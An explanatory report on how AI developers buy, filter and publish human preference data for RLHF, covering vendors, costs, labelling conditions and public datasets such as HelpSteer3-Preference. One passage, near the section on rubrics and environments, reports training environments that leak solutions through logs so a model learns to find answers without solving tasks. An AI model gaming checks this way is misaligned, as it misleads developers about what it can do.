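The buyer has only days after each delivery to train on the new comparisons, test the result, decide whether to put the new model in front of the labellers, and tell the vendor what to change. If the buyer's software or tests aren't ready, the labellers keep judging an old or faulty model and the buyer still pays. Buying written answers for instruction tuning is less rushed, because people write them from scratch and they don't go out of date when the model changes.

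Even experienced developers waste a lot of the preference data they buy. Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth never reaches a final model. He treats this as a normal cost of the work, but a group that can afford only one contract can't accept that waste as routine.

### Hugging Face's purchases

Hugging Face ran into this problem when it bought comparisons of answers from models it was training. The delivery period was six weeks, and the team was trying RLHF with human preferences for the first time. Interconnects reports that the team wasn't prepared well enough to get meaningful gains on its evaluations. In the last weeks, the team had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in.

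Lambert gives no scores and does not say how many comparisons the team bought, so readers cannot tell how good the data was or whether a more experienced group could have used it. He blames the team's preparation, not the labels. If he is right, a newcomer would need a working training process before the first batch arrived, as well as the money for a contract.

Hugging Face also commissioned a dataset called No Robots, which Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* presents as an example of buying human data the way the large labs do. The dataset got its name because people, not language models, wrote the answers. It has 10,000 prompts with one answer each, and Hugging Face modelled it on InstructGPT's instruction-tuning set, which was only slightly larger.

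No Robots shows that an open organisation can buy human data and publish it. But it has no comparisons, so it replaces the first of InstructGPT's datasets but not the second, which is needed to train the reward model.

### Llama 2's 14 batches

Meta's purchase for Llama 2 was much larger, at 1,418,091 comparisons collected in 14 batches. The paper gives the size of each batch. The first had 5,561 comparisons, the last had 249,356, and the final three made up 45% of the total.

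Meta's first batches were small, so mistakes in them would have cost little. It could have discarded the first three and lost less than 4% of its comparisons. A buyer that discards the first two of six equal batches loses a third of its data and so pays 50% more for each comparison it keeps.

Meta's labellers wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model, and chose one. They also marked how much better it was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta used these ratings in training by adding a margin, $m$, to the usual reward-model loss:

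$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

The margin is larger when the labeller saw a clearer difference. If the preferred answer already scores 1 point higher than the other, the loss is about 0.31 with no margin and about 0.69 with a margin of 1, which Meta tried for "significantly better". The larger loss pushes the two scores further apart in training. Using a margin is one way to get more information from each judgment than a simple choice provides.

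The reward models became more accurate as the data grew, and larger ones did better with the same amount of data. Accuracy had not levelled off, so more comparisons would probably have helped. Meta's final helpfulness model matched the labeller's choice only 63.2% of the time on Meta's own helpfulness test. It matched on 80.7% of the pairs where labellers rated one answer "significantly better" and 54.7% of those where they saw almost no difference.

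That average is lower than the accuracy Huang and colleagues got on summaries with about 93,000 comparisons, though the tests are too different to rank the two reward models. Llama 2's comparisons covered many kinds of conversation. As a chat model gets better, its answers also become more alike in quality, which makes it harder to predict which one a person will pick.

### What the comparisons might cost

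Neither Meta nor Hugging Face has published a price per comparison, but wages give a rough idea. If a comparison takes five minutes and the labeller earns $30 an hour, the labour costs $2.50. A vendor that pays two-thirds of its revenue to workers would then charge $3.75. The table uses this price along with a lower and a higher one, all of them illustrative.

| Assumed price per comparison | Comparisons for $500,000 | Cost of Llama 2's comparisons |
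|---|---:|---:|
| $1 | 500,000 | $1.4 million |
| $3.75 | about 133,000 | $5.3 million |
| $10 | 50,000 | $14.2 million |

The real price would depend on the work. Llama 2's labellers held conversations of several turns, which takes longer than reading two short answers, and a comparison of two legal memos might need an hour of a lawyer's time. Lambert puts the cost of fine-tuning data at more than $10 million in the Llama 3.1 period, but that figure covers more than preference data.

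At the middle price, a $500,000 contract would buy more comparisons than OpenAI's public summarisation set contains. Judging by the replications, that is enough to train a useful reward model for a narrow task. It would be less than a tenth of what Meta collected for a general assistant, and some of the comparisons would be calibration data that the buyer discards.

The largest developers can easily afford either purchase. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimates that each leading lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation. At the middle price, Llama 2's comparisons would cost about 0.5% of that.

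### The annotation firms in 2026

Scale AI was for years one of the largest suppliers to language model developers. In 2025 Meta bought a stake in it for a reported $14.3 billion (Tong, 2025, *ByteDance surpasses Meta plus Jensen Huang's fruitful trip in Beijing*). Scale's other customers were now buying from a company partly owned by a competitor. A competitor can learn from a lab's orders what the lab's models do badly and what the lab plans to improve, even if nobody copies the data.

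Google planned to leave Scale soon after the deal, according to a Reuters report cited in Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. By January 2026, several labs had mostly stopped using Scale, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). Scale still had some data contracts and produced evaluations, but other firms had taken over much of its business.

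Surge AI, one of the companies that sell this data, recruits many of its workers through a subsidiary called DataAnnotation. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry, puts Surge's 2024 revenue at more than $1 billion and Scale AI's at $870 million. Kourabi and Patel put Scale's revenue that year above $1.4 billion. Both companies were private, and the two sources may be counting different things, so it isn't clear which company had more revenue.

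Mercor has grown faster. It began in 2023 as a recruitment company that used AI to interview software engineers, then switched to supplying experts when AI developers kept asking for them. Its valuation reached $10 billion in October 2025, and in July 2026 The Information reported that it was planning to raise $500 million at a $20 billion valuation. In November, 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on the boom in data companies, still described the $20 billion round as under discussion.

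Mercor's accounts show how much this business depends on a few buyers. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, according to The Information, as relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue. It expects developers' share to fall below a third by 2030 as it sells to banks and other large companies, but it made that forecast while raising money.

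Buyers differ in how much they depend on Mercor. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team to rely less on outside vendors, and that xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" from the start. Anthropic uses more than a dozen vendors of training environments, which may help it keep prices down. Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, doubts that the newer data companies have any lasting advantage over one another.

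Growth so far has come mainly from large customers who want more expensive work, but more competition might eventually make it easier for small buyers to find a vendor.

### Chinese developers as customers

Some of those customers release open-weight models. Forbes reported in August 2026 that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Forbes got the figure from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who said it came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers all kinds of labelling and doesn't show how much the labs spend on comparisons.

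Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter that summarised the report, says Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs, while AfterQuery, a newer vendor, had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. At Mercor's mid-2026 revenue, that 2% would be roughly $25 million to $40 million a year. Together, these known sales would make up less than a fifth of the estimated $500 million, so either other vendors sell much more or the estimate is too high.

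The evidence that the trade exists is stronger than the evidence that it is this large. In a November investigation, the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine vendors, including Surge, Mercor and Turing, to work for Chinese labs. It also reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments did much to improve two open-weight models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Outsiders can't check this from the released weights.

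Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026, gives a different account in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. Researchers told him that the data industry's quality was relatively poor and that they often preferred to build data or environments themselves. ByteDance and Alibaba can use their own labelling teams. Both accounts could be true, since a lab may buy specialised material abroad and make the rest in-house. Researchers might also have been reluctant to discuss American suppliers with a visitor.

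Selling data to Chinese AI developers has become politically contentious for US vendors. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) quotes Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, who wants vendors to stop these sales if they also want US government contracts. By early December, the founders of two competitors, Scale and Micro1, had publicly criticised Mercor over its Chinese sales. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова) reports that Mercor's chief executive rejected the charge that the company was helping to copy American models. Mercor still plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is looking for more Chinese customers, according to *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (Osawa).

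These purchases matter when people use open-weight models to judge what open methods can do. If Moonshot or Alibaba trained a model partly on data from a commercial vendor, the model's strong results don't show that a fully open project could have matched it with public data.

### The people who do the labelling

Surge pays around $30 an hour, according to *Feeding the machine*, but workers were suing both Surge and Scale in California over unpaid wages, saying the companies had wrongly treated them as independent contractors. Pay is much lower in some other countries. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes underpaid Kenyan workers who train and moderate AI systems and have organised as the Data Labelers Association.

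凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, follows a writer it calls Katya. She had lost her marketing work to AI when she saw an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. The advertisement led to Mercor, where an AI interviewer called Melvin asked her about her CV. Mercor later offered her a job that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

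Katya joined several hundred people who were writing sample questions, ideal answers and lists of what made an answer good. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. She liked the job, but the project stopped two days after she began, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Mercor offered her another project on a Sunday evening. The introductory call began 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she could no longer stay awake.

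One worker's experience can't show how common these working conditions are, but it suggests how they could affect the data. Tired people make more mistakes. When a project ends suddenly, the workers who learned its instructions leave, and the next group has to learn them from scratch. Managers never told Katya whose model she was training or what it was for, which would make it harder to judge whether an answer suited the model's users.

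Vendors once hired people in poorer countries for fairly simple labelling, but now compete for highly skilled professionals, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. A doctor can catch an error in a medical answer that a general labeller would miss. But doctors and lawyers are unusual users, and a reward model trained on their choices will reflect their tastes as well as their knowledge.

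### Checking whether the labels are any good

Vendors screen applicants, monitor the workers they hire and have other workers review the output. Buyers can test a supplier's data by training one model with it and another without it, then comparing the results. 硅星人 reports that Chinese model developers have begun doing this more carefully and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was poor. The method works best for a company that can afford many training runs. A small team may have to rely on reading samples.

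Some problems are hard to spot that way. Labellers can give too much weight to the opening words of an answer, or prefer longer answers, and each choice may look reasonable on its own. People may also favour an answer that agrees with them, especially when they wrote the prompt. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has asked whether someone other than the prompt's writer should judge the answers. That is difficult in a long conversation, because somebody has to choose an answer before the next turn can begin.

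Labellers can also use a language model to do the work. Lambert says it is increasingly hard to guarantee that purchased data does not come partly or entirely from one, though he doesn't estimate how often this happens. 硅星人 relays reports of experts putting their names to synthetic data. A buyer of such data pays human prices for AI feedback and can't compare the two kinds of feedback, because it doesn't know which labels are which. It may also be training on the output of a model whose terms restrict that use.

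### The Mercor breach

On 30 March 2026, a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. The data allegedly included workers' personal details, recordings of their interviews, and source code. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports an asking price of $1 million for non-exclusive use. At the time, Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day.

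It isn't clear how much training data the hackers took, if any. They may have taken mostly information about workers, which would be serious for those people but of little use for training a model. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared its training methods had leaked, and had not resumed them by late July. Contractors filed a class-action lawsuit over their personal information.

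Since one vendor may work for several competing labs, a single theft could expose data from all of them. Customers are likely to ask for tighter control over who can see their data, which would make permission to publish even harder to get. A leak wouldn't help open projects much, because a respectable project could not build a public dataset from stolen files.

### From comparisons to rubrics and environments

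Developers have changed what they buy as their models have improved. By Llama 3.1, models could answer most ordinary requests better than the people paid to write examples, so demand for written answers was falling. Thomas Scialom, who led this stage of training at Meta, said he would spend his whole data budget on preference data. Two years later, experts were increasingly spending their time on rubrics and training environments.

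The limitations of comparisons mattered more as models took on professional work. *Feeding the machine* calls people's preferences between answers "a crude signal". A labeller may choose the more confident of two financial analyses without noticing that both contain the same error, and the comparison doesn't record the reason for the choice. According to 凤凰网, models trained on such judgments became good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run code to test whether it works.

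A rubric is an attempt to provide something similar where no such test exists. An expert lists what a good answer must contain and how much each point is worth, and a person or a language model checks an answer against the list. If $w_i$ is the weight of point $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, a simple score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

A rubric for advice on a lease might give 4 points for finding the relevant clause, 3 for reading it correctly, 2 for giving the notice period and 1 for writing clearly. An answer that finds the clause and gives the notice period, but misreads the clause and is unclear, would score 6 out of 10. A comparison would show only whether that answer was judged better than another, which might also have misread the clause.

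An environment lets the model carry out a task. For example, the model might be told to order certain items on a copy of a shopping site, and a program would then check the basket. Kourabi and Patel report that website copies often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which implies a total of at least several million dollars. More elaborate environments combine email, chat and programming tools. Lambert had heard of American labs spending more than $10 million on a single environment.

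Some buyers also want records of people at work. According to 硅星人, developers in China pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a job. Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million.

These products can have serious faults. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, after an examination of 138 of them found substantive problems in 59.4%. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through their logs of past code changes. A model may find the solution in those logs and learn to look for it instead of solving the task.

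Developers still use human comparisons because rubrics and programs are poor at measuring whether a poem is moving or a reply is kind. Companies also pay for comparisons to test models. Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses, according to Lambert.

One advantage of the newer products for open projects is that they stay useful much longer than comparisons, which lose value when the model changes. A rubric can score any answer to its question, and an environment can train one model after another. OpenAI, for example, buys websites and reuses them for later models. Outsiders could benefit in the same way if vendors or labs published more of this material. Most environment companies keep their work private and sell it to labs under exclusive contracts, though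 a few, such as Prime Intellect, share theirs openly.

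## What human preference data is public, and how good is it?

Anyone can download several large collections of human judgments, and a few are good enough to train strong reward models. The best general-purpose set is probably NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, released in 2025, for which paid specialists judged about 40,000 pairs of answers. That is less than 3% of the number Meta collected for Llama 2. Some other public sets are larger, but they have weaker answers, cover fewer kinds of work or serve a different purpose.

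### The main datasets

| Dataset | Released | Size | Who judged | Languages | Who wrote the answers | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | April 2022 | 169,352 comparisons | 115 crowd workers | English | Anthropic's models | MIT |
| Stanford Human Preferences | By April 2023 | 385,800 pairs | Reddit voters | English | Reddit users | See dataset page |
| OpenAssistant | April 2023 | 161,443 messages, 461,292 ratings | Volunteers | 35, mostly English and Spanish | Mostly volunteers | Apache 2.0 |
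| PRISM | April 2024 | 27,172 sets of rated answers | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | 99% English | 21 models | Own terms, which forbid identifying participants |
| MultiPref | 2024 | 10,461 pairs | 227 experts and crowd workers | English | Language models | See dataset page |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (NVIDIA) | October 2024 | 7,118 pairs, without ties | Scale AI's annotators | English | Several models | CC-BY-4.0 |
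| HelpSteer3-Preference (NVIDIA) | March 2025 | 40,476 pairs | Over 6,400 annotators from two vendors | English and 13 others | 17 models | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Community Alignment (Meta) | July 2025 | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 annotators in five countries | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Language models, including Llama | See dataset page |

The figures for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). *Pref-CTRL* (2026) gives the size of the Stanford set, and *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref. The MIT, Apache and CC-BY licences all allow commercial use.

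The datasets' sizes are hard to compare because they count different things. A comparison in Community Alignment is one person's choice among four answers. Each pair in HelpSteer3-Preference had at least three judges, so its 40,476 pairs needed more than 120,000 judgments. In MultiPref, two people with graduate degrees in the subject and two ordinary crowd workers judged each pair. The Stanford set uses Reddit votes from forums on subjects such as science, cooking and legal advice.

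The preference datasets released in 2026 seem to be narrow, although there may be other, lesser-known ones. *SenseAI* (2026) presents expert corrections to a model's judgments of financial sentiment. The dataset records the model's reasoning, its original label and the expert's correction, which together can serve as a preference pair. This could help a group building a financial classifier, but it would be of little use for learning what makes a good answer to most other requests. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from October, still lists HH-RLHF, released more than four years earlier, among the best-known preference datasets.

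### How NVIDIA made HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA took the prompts for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) from two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT. ShareGPT, which ends in April 2023, supplied the programming and non-English prompts. WildChat-1M, which ends a year later, supplied the general and scientific ones.

For each prompt, two of 17 models each wrote an answer. The models had between 2 billion and 340 billion parameters and were popular in August 2024. NVIDIA chose models whose terms allowed commercial use, and it signed a separate agreement with Mistral to release the answers from two of the models. It also replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies in longer conversations with replies from these models. This could make the user's next message look odd, but the researchers read about a hundred altered conversations and judged the problem rare.

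Scale AI provided the annotators for the general, scientific and programming prompts, and the vendor Translated provided those for the non-English prompts. Annotators needed a relevant degree for scientific prompts, software work experience for programming prompts, and fluency in the language for non-English prompts. They could search the web but not use a language model. They skipped requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset is a poor guide to those subjects.

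Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer was much better) to 3 (the second was much better). Annotators could not choose a tie, but they could mark both answers as invalid. They also wrote a sentence or two explaining each choice.

The annotators came from 77 countries or regions, but they were less varied within each part of the dataset. Some 85% of the annotators for general prompts, which make up 46% of the data, came from the United States, Britain and Canada. Over a third of the programming annotators came from India and Egypt.

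### Filtering and agreement

NVIDIA removed every pair that any annotator had marked as invalid. For each remaining pair, it averaged the three judgments closest to one another, but dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart.

Suppose five people score a pair of answers −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3. The three closest scores are 2, 2 and 3, which average 2.33, so the dataset records that the second answer is better, with a strength of 2. These three judgments agree closely, even though two of the five people preferred the first answer.

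NVIDIA measures agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa. This is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is how often one person gives the score $i$ while another gives $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen by chance. Squaring the difference gives larger disagreements more weight, so one between −3 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and 1.

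HelpSteer3-Preference has a very high kappa of 0.890, but NVIDIA calculated it after filtering. For the earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports the figure at each step. Kappa was 0.489 for the original judgments, 0.843 after NVIDIA removed outlying judgments and disputed pairs, and 0.878 after it also removed ties. The filtered figure shows that the remaining labels are consistent, which is useful for training, but it does not measure how often people agree about answers.

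In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) re-examined the individual judgments, including those on pairs NVIDIA had excluded. People preferred different answers in 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs and 39% of MultiPref's, even without counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight. Kappa was 0.389 for HelpSteer2, based on helpfulness ratings, and 0.268 for MultiPref.

The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to see why people disagreed. The most common reason was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other 53. Disputes also arose over formatting and over prompts open to more than one reading. Factual errors and other faults played a part in only 14% and 24% of disputes, respectively.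 Most disagreement was therefore about taste or interpretation, so a more careful annotator would not have settled it.

Ordinary reward models do not reflect this disagreement well. The researchers found that the models favoured one answer in a disputed pair about as strongly as in a pair that people agreed on, even when the training data included every individual judgment. Reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, instead of a single number, did better.

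Some judgments may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an opinion when asked for one, especially on questions of value. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority view on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Filtering can improve the labels by removing careless or arbitrary answers, but it can also remove the real preferences of a minority.

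### What label noise does to a reward model

Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but labellers mark the wrong answer a quarter of the time. A gets a label when someone who prefers it marks it correctly, or when someone who prefers B makes a mistake. The share of labels that favour A is

$$0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.70.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference rate $p$ corresponds to a score gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The true rate of 90% gives a gap of $\ln 9$, or 2.20, but the observed rate of 70% gives only 0.85. The reward model still ranks A first, but by less than 40% of the correct margin. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the language model towards A less strongly, unless the developer also reduces the penalty for drift.

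More labels of the same quality would make the 70% estimate more precise, but they would not recover the missing part of the gap. Even if everybody preferred A, only 75% of the labels would favour it, and the gap would be 1.10. Strong and mild preferences therefore become harder to tell apart.

Asking several people about each pair helps to identify the preferred response. If each label has a 70% chance of favouring response A, the majority of three will favour it 78% of the time. But the labels would look the same whether everyone preferred A and 30% of labels were mistakes, or nobody made mistakes and 30% of people preferred B. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as both noisy and different from person to person. A single label on each pair cannot separate the two, and HH-RLHF has only one annotator per prompt.

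Some evidence suggests that noise in HH-RLHF affects the models trained on it. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained very small language models on 30% of the dataset's human labels and used them to label the remaining pairs. They then trained larger models only on the labels the small models were most confident about. These larger models did better than ones trained on all the human labels for the same pairs.

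The small models had learned preferences from the same human labels, so the improvement probably came from leaving out mistakes and close calls. Each experiment ran only once, and a reward model scored the results, so it is uncertain whether people would notice the difference.

### Results with HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred an answer, and its researchers tested ways to use this in training. Instead of subtracting a margin, as Meta did for Llama 2, one method multiplies the usual loss by the strength of the preference, $m$:

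$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

A "much better" judgment has $m = 3$, so it counts as much as three copies of the same pair judged "slightly better". On HelpSteer2-Preference, this weighting raised a reward model's score on the RewardBench test from 91.5% to 92.7%, while the margin method gave no improvement. The researchers also used the new loss for HelpSteer3-Preference.

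They trained one reward model on the English parts of the new dataset and another on the multilingual part, both starting from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tested both on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which check whether a reward model can pick the correct answer from a pair. They then trained the same Llama model with RLHF in separate runs, using each of the two reward models and an older NVIDIA one.

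| Reward model | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | MT Bench after RLHF | Arena Hard after RLHF | WildBench after RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original Llama model) | – | – | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual | 82.4 | 69.4 | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, English | 79.9 | 73.7 | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| Older model, HelpSteer2 data | 70.7 | 66.9 | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 |

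All three reward models improved the Llama model, and the English one helped most. This is good evidence that public human data can improve an already tuned open-weight model. However, the last three tests were marked by language models, which often score longer answers higher. The English reward model does too, so part of its advantage may come from this shared bias.

Of the three reward models, the multilingual one had the highest RM-Bench score but led to the smallest improvement after RLHF. Its RLHF run also used the multilingual prompts, which may have been poor preparation for mostly English tests.

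NVIDIA reports an improvement of about ten percentage points over the best earlier reward models, but the new data explains only part of the gain. A reward model trained on the older HelpSteer2-Preference data from the same Llama 3.3 starting point scored 77.3% on RM-Bench. On that benchmark, changes to the starting model and training method account for more than half of the 11.7-point lead over NVIDIA's older reward model.

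A reward model trained on the whole dataset scored 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench, worse than models trained on the English or the multilingual part alone. A model trained only on the programming part scored a surprisingly low 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions. The annotators had followed instructions to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks test only correctness.

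NVIDIA got better results from the full dataset using generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. The best reached 84.2% on RM-Bench, or 85.5% when it averaged 32 attempts. Each judgment takes over a hundred times as much compute, which makes this approach impractical for most RLHF.

The annotators' written explanations have also been useful to other researchers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasons for preferring an answer with the reasons people gave in HelpSteer3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often picked the right answer for a bad reason. The researchers then rewarded two smaller models for giving reasons similar to the human ones, and both did better than when the reward depended only on picking the right answer. This would not have been possible with a dataset that recorded only people's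 choices, as most public datasets do.

### Two vendors, two patterns of judgment

Scale AI's annotators mostly expressed clear preferences on the new dataset, with scores concentrated around −2 and 2. Translated's annotators gave far more cautious scores, most often around 0 after averaging.

The researchers offer two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts, which came from ShareGPT, may have been easier. ShareGPT users were talking to weaker models and may have kept their requests simple, which would have made different models' answers closer in quality.

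Neither explanation alone fits all of NVIDIA's data. Scale AI's annotators judged answers to ShareGPT prompts in both HelpSteer2-Preference and the programming data, but they gave clear verdicts only on the programming answers, while the HelpSteer2-Preference scores were concentrated around 0. Scale AI might have changed how it trained annotators between the two projects, or programming answers might differ more obviously than others. Giving the same pairs to both vendors would help to settle the question.

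The two reward models trained on these judgments also respond differently to answer length. When both answers are short, each model picks the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer is longer, accuracy falls to 59.8% for the English model but only to 78.3% for the multilingual model. A project that combines datasets from several vendors may unknowingly mix different ways of judging answers.

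### How preference data ages

HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant are still free to use, but their answers are poor by current standards. In a PRISM comparison that illustrates the problem, a participant asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL named Jacob Zuma, who had left office years before, while GPT-4 correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa, and the participant preferred GPT-4's answer. A reward model can learn from this to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, but it learns little about choosing between two good answers, which it must do to help train a strong model.

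Reward models trained on older datasets do badly in the RewardBench category that tests whether they can tell a great answer from a good one. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, reward models built on Llama 3 70B scored no more than 60% in this category when trained on HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant or the first HelpSteer dataset, and over 80% when trained on HelpSteer2. NVIDIA had more people judge each answer in HelpSteer2 than in the first HelpSteer, and removed more of the disputed cases. The first HelpSteer was less than a year older, so age can't fully explain the difference in scores.

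Prompts become outdated too, because people ask more of better models. The conversation leading up to the judged answers averages 711 characters in HelpSteer2-Preference and 2,638 in HelpSteer3-Preference, whose prompts include longer programming tasks. Some answers will also be out of date now, because NVIDIA told its annotators to judge them by what was true at the end of July 2024.

Most older sets contain only English, and OpenAssistant's non-English data is mainly Spanish. HelpSteer3-Preference added 8,063 pairs in 13 languages other than English, but 30% of them are in Chinese and only about 2% (around 170 pairs) are in Indonesian. All of its programming prompts are in English.

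HelpSteer3-Preference is itself ageing, since its answers come from models that were popular more than two years ago.

### Different people prefer different models

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to find out how much judgments depend on who makes them. They asked 1,500 people about their backgrounds and values, then had them talk to language models about subjects they chose. Each person saw answers from up to four models and rated them on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The models were told to keep their answers to 50 words, to limit the effect of length on the ratings.

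The ranking of the 21 models depended on the participants and the subject. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Zephyr, another small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything. Random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

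No model suited everyone. Even the most popular one in the American sample was people's first choice at most 45% of the time when it was shown with three others. The researchers also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white Americans, the model they chose was good for the population on average but worse for people who were not white.

PRISM was cheap compared with a vendor's contract. Its 1,500 participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so their pay came to about £16,000, excluding recruitment fees and the researchers' own work. The dataset is small, and its participants all spoke English and were more often white, Western and educated than the world's population.

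A preference dataset needs varied answers as well as varied annotators. Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious person who wanted the first kind has to choose one of them anyway, and the dataset records that choice without showing that they wanted something else.

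Researchers asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers that the researchers had written or edited to express different values. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. The models' English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41% of participants. Four answers from the same model usually included none that expressed traditional values.

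When the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They then tested whether models could learn particular values from each kind of set. Models fine-tuned on ordinary answers barely changed, beating their original versions only about half the time, while those trained on the more varied answers won around 70% to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, the experiment shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but not that people would like the resulting models better.

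Meta used this method to collect Community Alignment, paying annotators between $28 and $90 an hour. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions are divided instead of inferring it from one or two labels. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. The dataset is therefore particularly useful for studying disagreement or training models for different groups. It is less clear how well it would train a general assistant, because the answers were meant to differ in values, and many everyday requests depend more on accuracy and skill.

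### Has anyone released a model with all of its human preference data?

Lambert writes in his textbook that no open model has both fully open human preference data and published collection methods. In a lecture for the accompanying course, he says that "very few" have both and names the HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. The difference depends mostly on what counts as fully open.

Anyone can download NVIDIA's prompts, answers and preferences. The paper on HelpSteer3-Preference names the vendors and the models that wrote the answers, explains the filtering, and prints the annotators' guidelines, which define each rating. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA released both the reward model and the language model it trained with that reward model. Another group could repeat the preference training or use the guidelines to commission similar data.

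The models are not fully open, because NVIDIA started from Llama models whose training data Meta has not released. Meta had also tuned those models on its own preference data. The public comparisons therefore account for only the last part of the training, and nobody outside Meta can repeat the rest.

The comparisons also differ from those a leading lab would buy for its own model. The answers in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models, but none was the Llama model that NVIDIA later trained, so the data was not on-policy. The release shows how to collect good comparisons once, but not how to collect them over repeated rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2.

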